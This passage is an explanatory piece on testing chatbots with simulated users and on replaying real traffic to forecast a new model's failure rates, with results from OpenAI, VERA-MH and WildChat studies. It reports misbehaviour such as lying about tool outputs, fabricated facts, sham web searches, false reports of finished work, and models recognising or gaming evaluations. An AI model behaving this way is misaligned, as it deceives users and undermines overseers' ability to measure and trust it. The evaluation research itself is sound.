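Developers want to test chatbots that nobody has used yet, so a simulated user has to react sensibly to behaviour absent from its training data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google experiment that tests this. Paid participants held more than 4,000 conversations with a clothes-shopping assistant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a helpful agent or to one designed to misread keywords and search badly, without telling them that there were two. Afterwards, participants reported their satisfaction and frustration at each turn.

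The team then built three simulated users from Gemini models. One had only instructions, one saw similar human conversations before each message, and one was fine-tuned on the transcripts. Each went through three checks:

- **Overall statistics.** The researchers compared message lengths, rejected recommendations and similar totals with those of people.
- **Human-likeness.** A trained discriminator estimated whether each conversation was real, much as in tests of synthetic prompts.
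- **Reaction to change.** A simulated user that had learned only from conversations with the good agent had to deal with the bad one.

The two simulated users that had human examples matched the overall statistics more closely than the one given only instructions. None did well on human-likeness. The discriminator identified nearly all the simulated conversations, and even the fine-tuned model was recognizable by its flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking.

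The third check is the most informative. The simulated user with only instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad agent. The other two became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, although nobody in their human examples had used that agent. A simulated user can evidently be easy to detect as simulated and still react in the right direction, which matters more than grammar for predicting how people will respond to a new chatbot.

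A bad shopping assistant is a fairly easy case to simulate, though, because its failures annoy users, while a chatbot that flatters people or encourages a delusion may please them. A simulated user's frustration with poor search results is little evidence that it would respond to flattery as a vulnerable person does.

The human examples also seem hard to replace with synthetic ones. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending a month trying to train simulated users on model-written replies to Reddit posts. The training score climbed steadily on 10,000 synthetic replies but barely moved on about 10,000 real ones. A different company's model could predict GPT-4o-mini's replies very well, while people's replies were much more varied. For instance, people mocked the original poster, which the models hardly ever did.

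### The dataset behind the simulated user

Training on real conversations raises the question of whose conversations they are. After showing that a classifier could tell public chat datasets apart, Suh and Chang trained a separate simulated user on each of the seven. They gave all of them the same 100 school maths problems and 100 programming problems to bring to two assistants, Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The simulated users had to keep each message to 25 words, so they usually had to explain a problem over several turns. These are the percentages of conversations in which the assistant reached the right answer:

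| Simulated user trained on | Maths, Qwen | Maths, Llama | Programming, Qwen | Programming, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 9.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| WildChat-4.8M | 16.2 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| LMSYS | 18.2 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| ShareChat | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| ShareGPT | 24.8 | 14.4 | 21.2 | 9.8 |
| Arena | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 12.6 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 7.8 |

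Qwen's success rate in maths ranged from 9.6% to 26.8%, a factor of 2.8, although the assistant and the problems stayed the same. The rates are probably so low because the simulated users explained the problems badly. That makes the test extreme, but real people also explain things badly, and how badly depends on who they are.

The gap between the two assistants also depended on which data the simulated user was trained on. In maths, the assistants were level with the user trained on WildChat-1M, but Qwen led by about ten points with the one trained on ShareGPT. Qwen still came out ahead in 13 of the 14 comparisons, though many of its leads were within the margin of error.

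When Suh and Chang tested simulated users on each dataset, the one trained on that dataset predicted its messages best, and the ranking of the others varied by dataset. A simulated user fit a target dataset better when a classifier picked the training conversations that most resembled the target than when the same number were picked at random. For three of the seven targets, it did better even with half as much data. A company could use a small sample of its own traffic to choose suitable public conversations this way, but outsiders don't have that sample.

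### Testing chatbots on mental health

Tests of how chatbots handle mental health rely heavily on simulated users, because researchers can't reasonably ask suicidal people to try a chatbot that may be unsafe. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests responses to suicide risk with 100 personas that differ in age, money worries, isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. The early simulated users wrote several flawless paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and described their state of mind between asterisks. New instructions made the messages shorter and told the simulated users to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many now end the conversation in apparent frustration.

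It is hard to establish whether that is realistic. Clinicians agreed well with one another about which replies were safe, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, and about as well with the automated judge. But they were all rating the same simulated conversations, so their agreement is not evidence that a person at risk would have written the user's messages. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may judge realism by comparison with therapy sessions, while people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

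The biases in ordinary simulated users could easily make a chatbot look safer than it is. For example, a user who discloses too much makes the danger easy to spot. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), found that newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide openly. Most still helped too readily with farewell notes and fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. If the simulated user explained why they needed the note, the test wouldn't show whether the model can recognize distress that the user hasn't stated.

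Simulated conversations can also be much shorter than real ones. The SIM-VAIL audit covered nine chatbots and 810 simulated conversations of at most 10 turns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Real delusional spirals can run to thousands of messages. Longer simulations may not help if the simulated user goes back to writing like an assistant.

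Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that after testing chatbots with written scenarios, the researcher Jared Moore became convinced that simulations weren't enough and turned to collecting real chat logs. As a compromise, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent anonymized patterns to Transluce, which used them to make its simulated users more realistic. This should help more with what the simulated users bring up than with how they write. But Transluce didn't receive the conversations themselves, so it couldn't directly compare its simulated users with them.

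### When a simulated user is good enough

The strongest evidence for simulated users in this field comes from *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025). It trained a simulated user for mental-health support chatbots against a discriminator, the approach that the Fellows researchers had tried on single prompts and abandoned. The fine-tuned simulator exposed far more of the chatbots' problems than a model that was only prompted, and adversarial training made the simulated users more varied and more like real ones. Failure rates in simulation correlated strongly with those in real use.

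That is a better test than asking whether the messages look human, because it checks the result a developer needs. A developer can use a strong correlation to identify which failures are relatively common, but not to predict how common they are, since a simulated user that triggered every failure at half its real rate would have a perfect correlation.

Finding a failure requires even less, since a single unsafe reply gives the developer something to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. That seems reasonable for customer service, where people can safely play the customer.

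The mix of simulated users also affects estimates of how often a failure will happen. In VERA-MH, 90 of the 100 personas have some risk of suicide. This is a sensible way to find unsafe replies, but the resulting failure rate doesn't predict how often a chatbot will fail with its ordinary users.

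## Replaying real conversations to test a new model

Deployment simulation draws messages at random from production traffic and has a new model answer them, rather than using a hand-picked mix of users like VERA-MH's. OpenAI published its main results with the method in June 2026, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it among the company's methods.

### Why chosen prompts can't give a failure rate

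A model's failure rate in use is an average over every kind of message, weighted by how common each kind is:

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of message of (share of traffic × failure rate on that kind)

A test made of hostile prompts measures only the failure rate on hostile prompts. If a model gives unsafe replies to 5% of them, users will get 500 such replies per 10 million messages when one message in 1,000 is hostile in this way, but only five when one in 100,000 is. The test score is 5% in both cases. The test also leaves out unsafe replies to ordinary messages, which could make up most of the total because ordinary messages are far more common.

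OpenAI's Challenging Prompts have this problem even though real users wrote them. They are messages from production traffic that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of the prompts about hate and 5.4% of the sexual ones. The order was reversed in production, where disallowed sexual content was six times as common as hateful content, at 69.4 replies per 100,000 compared with 11.4.

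Testing a new model on messages that an old model handled badly is a poor way to find mistakes that only the new model makes. Synthetic prompts can cover those mistakes if someone anticipates them, but their mix of subjects comes from the generator rather than from real users, and generating their wording introduces further error.

Williams and colleagues tried to predict failure rates in real use from scores on Challenging Prompts. For each kind of failure, they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' scores to their rates in use. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with crimes such as fraud, they predicted 0.7 replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 11.4.

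### From a logged conversation to a forecast

Deployment simulation begins with a random sample of user messages from the recent traffic of a released model. For each message, the researchers keep a prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message. The tenant with the deposit dispute sent three messages, so that conversation could supply three prefixes. If the sample included "shorter", the prefix would contain the question about repainting, the old model's answer, the request for an email, the old model's draft and the word "shorter". Because each message has the same chance of selection, the method estimates failures per reply, and long conversations count for more than short ones.

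The new model then writes the next reply, which in this case means shortening an email that a different model drafted. The simulation ends there because no user has responded to the new reply. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but those experiments were preliminary. A model that slowly draws a user into a delusion does so through its own earlier replies, but the earlier replies in a prefix all come from the old model.

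Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI also looks for unknown failures in real traffic, where it can use users' reactions as a clue. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) explains that language models can look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and then work out whether the chatbot was at fault. Such conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. An audit of replayed conversations lacks this clue because no user reacts to the new replies.

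The researchers add any new failures to their list, fix a set of grading instructions for each failure, and have a language model grade the replies. The notation for the resulting rates has an arrow that runs from the model writing the replies to the model whose traffic supplied the prefixes:

r_c(X → Y) = share of replies with failure c when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic

r_c(X) = share of replies with failure c when X is in use

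The forecast for GPT-5.4 was therefore r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2), which served as an estimate of r_c(GPT-5.4).

After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's traffic. They check whether the list missed any important failure, whether each rate moved in the direction they forecast, and how close the forecast was. Using the same graders both times makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rates.

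Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Besides the exclusions described in the first section, they excluded traffic from the API, Codex, OpenAI employees and models other than the "Thinking" versions. The results therefore apply to ordinary chat on personal accounts, among people who let OpenAI use their data. The excluded traffic may well have different failure rates, especially in the API, where developers write their own instructions for the model.

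### How well the forecasts did

The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
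| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The least accurate forecast, off by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, the sham web searches described in the first section. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

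OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across the three releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates the forecasts' accuracy. Some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly preserves their order will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, repeating GPT-5.2's rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5.

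#### Rises and falls

The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts at predicting which failures would become more or less common. The two can be compared on nine kinds of disallowed content over the three releases, which gives 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts got it right in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

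The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. But three of those five concern extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts, so that test couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall. The simulation forecast nearly the same rate, 1.3 per 100,000, for all three models, and it got the direction right because the previous model's rate happened to be below 1.3 twice and above it once. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation is probably better at this task, but ten cases are too few to show by how much.

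#### Against a forecast of no change

A developer who expects every rate to stay the same needs no simulation at all, so this is the baseline that matters most. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual count of failures:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures among N replies. A lower score is better. The simulation scored lower than a forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 failure types, but its average score was slightly worse. If each failure type's result were equally likely to go either way, the average would be at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time (p-value 0.66), so the study does not support the hypothesis that the simulation beats a forecast of no change.

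This score gives most weight to common failures, and two of them largely decided the outcome. Lying about tools counted heavily in the simulation's favour, and fabricated facts counted slightly more heavily against it. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. The result is therefore better read as a lack of evidence that the simulation adds anything than as proof that it adds nothing.

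Among the 11 failures whose actual rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller multiplicative error for 8. Developers most need to know about these failures, but they can't identify them until after the release. Before then, a forecast of a large change might be right, as it was for lying about tools, or badly wrong, as it was for calculator hacking.

#### Corrections to the preregistered analysis

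Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by publicly filing their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The researchers found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. The code that turned Challenging Prompts scores into rates had an error, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. A copying error also put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the wrong figure had made a forecast of no change look much worse than it was.

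| Version | Better than no change | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The corrections were unfavorable to the researchers' own method, which is a reason to trust their account. They also acknowledge that they made the correction after seeing the results, so the final advantage over Challenging Prompts isn't confirmatory, even though its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the March forecasts could have informed a decision to release GPT-5.4, and they didn't significantly beat either baseline.

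#### Finding a new failure

The simulation would have found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in this period. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they found it when they later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new failures, so the model couldn't serve as a second case. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out new types of failure that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit detects any type of failure that occurs at least ten times, which they didn't test.

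### Old prefixes and an imperfect copy of ChatGPT

A forecast can be wrong because people sent the new model different messages, or because the test set-up differed from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these by having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic after the release. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

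The first factor measures prefix error, because only the prefixes change while the model and set-up stay the same. The second measures environment error, because the prefixes come from the right traffic and only the set-up differs. The two errors can partly cancel each other, as mentioned in the first section.

Environment error caused most of the largest misses. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The prefixes therefore explain at most that much of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, and the environment explains the remaining factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that replies were generated with a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed.

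That helps the method, because engineers can improve a copy of a product more easily than they can predict what people will type. A developer can also measure part of the environment error before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the result with its real rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the same adjustment makes the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing clearly worse, so the bias is not stable enough for a simple correction.

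More recent prefixes would probably help too. Williams and colleagues drew theirs from a long period to allow for seasonal changes, and later thought this might have been a mistake. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. But OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks, so shifts in traffic may explain only part of the variation.

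### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each complete conversation was real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody might be checking or grading the model.

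| Share of conversations, per cent | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says "evaluation" | 5.4 | 5.1 | 98.9 to 100 |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0 to 26.8 |
| Metagaming | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.8 to 76.0 |

Replayed traffic was much closer to real traffic than any traditional test was, except that capability tests never led the model to mention an alignment test. The detector relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real traffic mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

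The 5.4% and 5.1% figures are close partly because the detector relies on the form of the request, and replayed conversations contain real users' requests. The result shows that replaying adds no obvious giveaway. Training a classifier to tell real replies from replayed ones would be a harder test.

The detector also measures what a model can infer when asked, which is different from what it reasons about during a task. The detector classified every conversation from SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, as an evaluation, but GPT-5.2's reasoning in those conversations never mentioned an alignment test.

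Newer models seem more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技. The figure isn't comparable with those for GPT-5.2, because the tests and definitions differ, and it doesn't show how Mythos 5.2 would react to replayed conversations. But a more suspicious model might detect things that GPT-5.2 missed, such as earlier replies in a prefix that don't sound like its own.

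A model's suspicion that it is being tested comes partly from the task and partly from the artificial test set-up. To separate the two, AISI wrote summaries of coding tasks that its own staff had given to Claude Code and ran them through its set-up. If a model is suspicious of an ordinary task, the set-up is probably the cause.

It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts results. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

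Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations, contrary to the common assumption that models behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

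On this evidence, a model's wrong guess about what the examiner wants does more damage than its suspicion that it is being tested, and a traditional test can make a model look worse than it is. Replayed conversations should help in either case, because an ordinary request, such as a tenant asking for a shorter email, gives a model little reason to guess at a hidden purpose.

### Simulating tools for agents

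An agent's next step often depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run tests and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. By the time researchers replay the task, the files have changed. They also can't give an unreleased model access to live systems, because it might delete or leak something, which is the kind of harm they want to forecast.

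Williams and colleagues instead had a language model invent the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn, and used GPT-5.4 as the tool simulator. The simulator had four resources:

- the original conversation, so that it could repeat a recorded response if the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
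- a searchable collection of responses to tools in other conversations
- read-only access to network services, to see what a request would probably have returned

The original conversation also lets the simulator reproduce unexpected tool failures, such as a service that was briefly offline. These matter because they often lead agents to misbehave.

The researchers gave a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 the start of each task and two versions of the final turn, and it had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each resource tested on its own raised this rate, and combining them raised it further.

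The usual doubts about win rates apply to the 49.5% figure, as do some specific to this test. Over eight rounds, the researchers alternately improved the simulator's instructions and the discriminator's, so the figure describes how the simulator did against one particular discriminator. The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had a complete record of the code, and tasks that depend on other people's systems are probably harder to imitate. The original conversation is also less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, so the simulation is likely to be least realistic where the model's behaviour has changed most.

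A more direct check compared rates of misaligned behaviour in simulation and in real use. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, the rates were close, roughly within the margin of error. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted higher rates than GPT-5.4's in most categories. The recorded responses fit best when a model repeats its own work, so the GPT-5.4 result doesn't establish that the prediction for GPT-5.5 was equally good.

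### Failures too rare to appear

Random sampling finds common failures easily and rare ones hardly at all. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of n is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 9.5% chance of including it (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000). A 95% chance would require a sample of about 30 million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times daily.

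Finding no failures in a million conversations is therefore weak reassurance. With 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above about three in a million, and the failure in this example is 30 times rarer than that. If that failure were catastrophic, such as giving detailed help with a biological weapon, the developer would learn of it after release.

Estimating how often a failure occurs takes more data than finding one example. With ten cases, chance alone typically moves the count by about three, or 30%. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, finding ten cases would require about 100 million conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Most of the 20 failures it tracked are more common than that, but extremist content from GPT-5 was rarer, at about one reply in a million.

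#### Sampling the risky conversations more heavily

As a remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest drawing more of the sample from conversations in which a failure is likely, then correcting for the oversampling, though they haven't yet tested this. The correction multiplies the failure rate in each group by that group's share of the traffic and adds up the results, as in the formula for the failure rate in use.

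Suppose the failure happens only when people ask about dangerous germs, and one conversation in 1,000 is about them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations overall then occurs once in 10,000 of these. If a classifier picks out 100,000 such conversations from a day's traffic of 100 million, the new model will fail in about ten of them. The estimated rate is 0.001 × 10 / 100,000, or one in 10 million, which matches the true rate. The new model has to answer only 100,000 prefixes instead of 100 million, although the classifier still has to process all 100 million.

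Weighted sampling works well for dangers that somebody has already identified, but much less well for unexpected ones. If half the failures come from conversations that look harmless, the developer has to sample those as well. A random 900,000 of them would have only about a 4% chance of containing a failure, so the estimate would usually be half the true rate. If the sample did contain one, that failure would represent about 111 conversations in the day's traffic and raise the estimate to more than ten times the true rate.

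### Requests that nobody has made yet

People ask a chatbot for things they think it can do. Suppose a new model can, for the first time, log in to a letting agency's website and file a deposit dispute. Many tenants would ask it to, but in the old model's logs they ask only for advice and emails. Replaying those logs would test the new model's advice and emails but miss the risk that it files a false claim or gives away a password. Sampling more of the old conversations or weighting them differently wouldn't help, because none of them contains such a request.

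The evidence that old prefixes work well comes from a favourable case, because the GPT-5 models followed one another within months and did broadly similar things. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden change in abilities. News events, new tools and changes in which conversations a company may use could also make recent traffic a poor guide.

For new abilities, developers still depend on invented tests, including ones in which experts try to make the model misbehave. They could also release the ability to a small group first and replay that group's conversations before offering it to everyone. Those conversations would contain the new kind of request, though early users are seldom typical of later ones.

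## Using WildChat in safety tests when private traffic is unavailable

An outside evaluator who wants to replay real conversations through a new model has to use public datasets, which are old and come from unusual users. Outsiders who build safety tests from WildChat often pick out its most troublesome requests. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for instance, used a series of language models to filter millions of WildChat queries for ones that bring out undesirable behaviour, and turned those into 960 checks. Such a set can reveal faults but can't show how often a model fails in real use, for the same reason that OpenAI's Challenging Prompts can't.

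Sheahan and Carroll tested whether a random sample of WildChat could replace production traffic in a deployment simulation. Because they work at OpenAI, they could compare the simulation's predictions with real failure rates.

### Replaying WildChat through five models

Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations from the original WildChat and used five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) to replace the last chatbot reply in each. A grader based on GPT-5 checked for 11 kinds of disallowed content and eight kinds of misalignment, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They compared the resulting failure rates with production rates estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

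The researchers had little reason to expect good predictions from WildChat. Its conversations were two to three years old, and the users had agreed to their publication. About two thirds had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The sample was also small enough that it might well contain no examples of the rarest failures, such as extremist content, which GPT-5.2 produced in only 0.8 of every 100,000 replies in actual use.

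Even so, the WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the production rates, presumably on logarithmic scales, since the rates span four orders of magnitude. If so, they explain about 42% of the variation in production rates (0.65²). About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the WildChat rate is 50 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 550. Predictions this precise can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but they usually can't settle whether a model is safe to release.

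WildChat also revealed differences between models. GPT-5.1's sham web searches, or calculator hacking, appeared at a similar rate in the WildChat replies and in real use, although the old conversations contained no sign of this behavior. For each failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by WildChat rate and by production rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which corresponds to ordering about 70% of model pairs correctly.

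Williams and colleagues got 63.9% of pairs right with three of the models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An outsider who used WildChat to choose the model less prone to a particular failure would therefore pick the wrong one about a third of the time.

### Why two papers report different errors

Williams and colleagues' paper, which OpenAI published on the same day as Sheahan and Carroll's post, puts WildChat's average multiplicative error at 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The two publications describe closely related experiments, but their figures look very different:

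| | Sheahan and Carroll | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Error over all failures | 95% within a factor of 11 | 2.44 on average |
| Average error on misalignment | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The two figures are compatible because 11 is the factor that nearly all the predictions were within, while 2.44 is an average. The averages for misalignment differ mainly because Sheahan and Carroll included two more models, o3 and GPT-5. If both are simple averages over much the same failures, the error for those two models must have averaged about 5. Sheahan and Carroll also used a slightly different list of failures, which included biological risk but left out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors.

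The advantage of private data over WildChat is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00014). For outsiders, though, it may be more useful to compare WildChat with the production rates that Williams and colleagues published. An evaluator could assume that OpenAI's next model will fail as often as its last. For GPT-5.4, this assumption gave a median error of about 1.5, so it may well predict better than WildChat when little changes between models. But it would miss any new failure, and it relies entirely on the company's own figures.

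### Agent work and hidden reasoning

The predictions were much less accurate for the six misalignment categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents: lying about tools, calculator hacking, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresenting finished work, and promising to work in the background. They report that "raw multiplicative errors" were about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories.

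That number is hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. A multiplicative error can't be less than 1, so the six categories would have an average error of at least 37. The average over all eight misalignment categories would then be at least 28, but Sheahan and Carroll report 3.6. They must have calculated the two figures differently, and a few very large errors may account for most of the 37. The six categories also did significantly worse on a statistical score designed for rare events, so the weakness is real, though its size is unclear.

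Calculator hacking is one of the six, so the accurate result for GPT-5.1 doesn't show that WildChat will measure the same failure accurately in other models. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, which is used for far less agent work than Codex, so WildChat would probably predict Codex's failures even less accurately.

Outsiders face another difficulty because companies seldom reveal a model's full written reasoning. OpenAI's definition of a fabricated fact depends on that reasoning, because the model must present something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only modestly in both publications, and Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.115). But an average over so few categories can hide a large increase in one of them, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly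 tripled.

Neither experiment fully reproduced the conditions an outside evaluator would face. Sheahan and Carroll ran WildChat through the same full system they used to measure production rates, so the results describe the deployed product and not the model alone. An evaluator using the API may lack ChatGPT's standing instructions, search tool and safety filters. Such differences caused most of the largest prediction errors when OpenAI replayed its own traffic, so outsiders' average error would probably be above 2.44.

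### How a skewed dataset can give a roughly correct rate

WildChat gives a badly distorted picture of what people ask, as the comparison with Bing Copilot showed. It can still predict some failure rates because a distorted mix of topics matters only if the model fails more often on some topics than on others:

error in the failure rate = sum over topics of (public share − real share) × failure rate on that topic

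Suppose a public dataset has three times as much writing as real traffic, too little advice and code, and no agent tasks at all. Two invented failures show how much this matters:

| Topic | Real traffic, % | Public dataset, % | Rude replies per 100,000 | False reports of finished work per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 45 | 25 | 120 | 10 |
| Writing | 20 | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| Code | 25 | 15 | 100 | 10 |
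| Agent tasks | 10 | 0 | 110 | 1,000 |
| **Overall rate in real traffic** | | | **106** | **109** |
| **Overall rate in public dataset** | | | **93** | **10** |

The same errors in WildChat's topic shares distort some estimated failure rates much more than others. The model is rude about equally often whatever people ask, so WildChat gives nearly the right rate of rudeness. It misreports its own work mostly in agent tasks, so WildChat makes this failure look almost 11 times rarer than it is.

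The largest possible error is the total variation distance between the two mixes multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. The distance here is 40 percentage points, or 0.4. For rude replies, the gap is 40 per 100,000, so the error can be at most 0.4 × 40 = 16 per 100,000. For false reports of finished work, the error could be as large as 396 per 100,000.

This explanation fits Sheahan and Carroll's results. A model can harass someone in almost any conversation, but it can lie about a tool's output only if the request leads it to use a tool. Breaking failure rates down by topic would test the explanation directly. Assuming that rates are usually steady would be risky, since *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural changes in what users ask are associated with worse performance after deployment.

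A sample with a skewed mix of topics can still rank models correctly, even if it gets their failure rates wrong. If one model fails twice as often as another on every topic, any mix of topics will put the two in the right order. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a test with questions on 57 subjects. Giving more weight to science and engineering lowered the best model's score from 79.7% to 77.6%, but the order of all 15 models stayed the same. Safety failures may vary less consistently across topics than exam scores do. If one model fails mainly on code and another mainly on fiction, which one looks safer depends on the mix of topics.

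### Reweighting by topic

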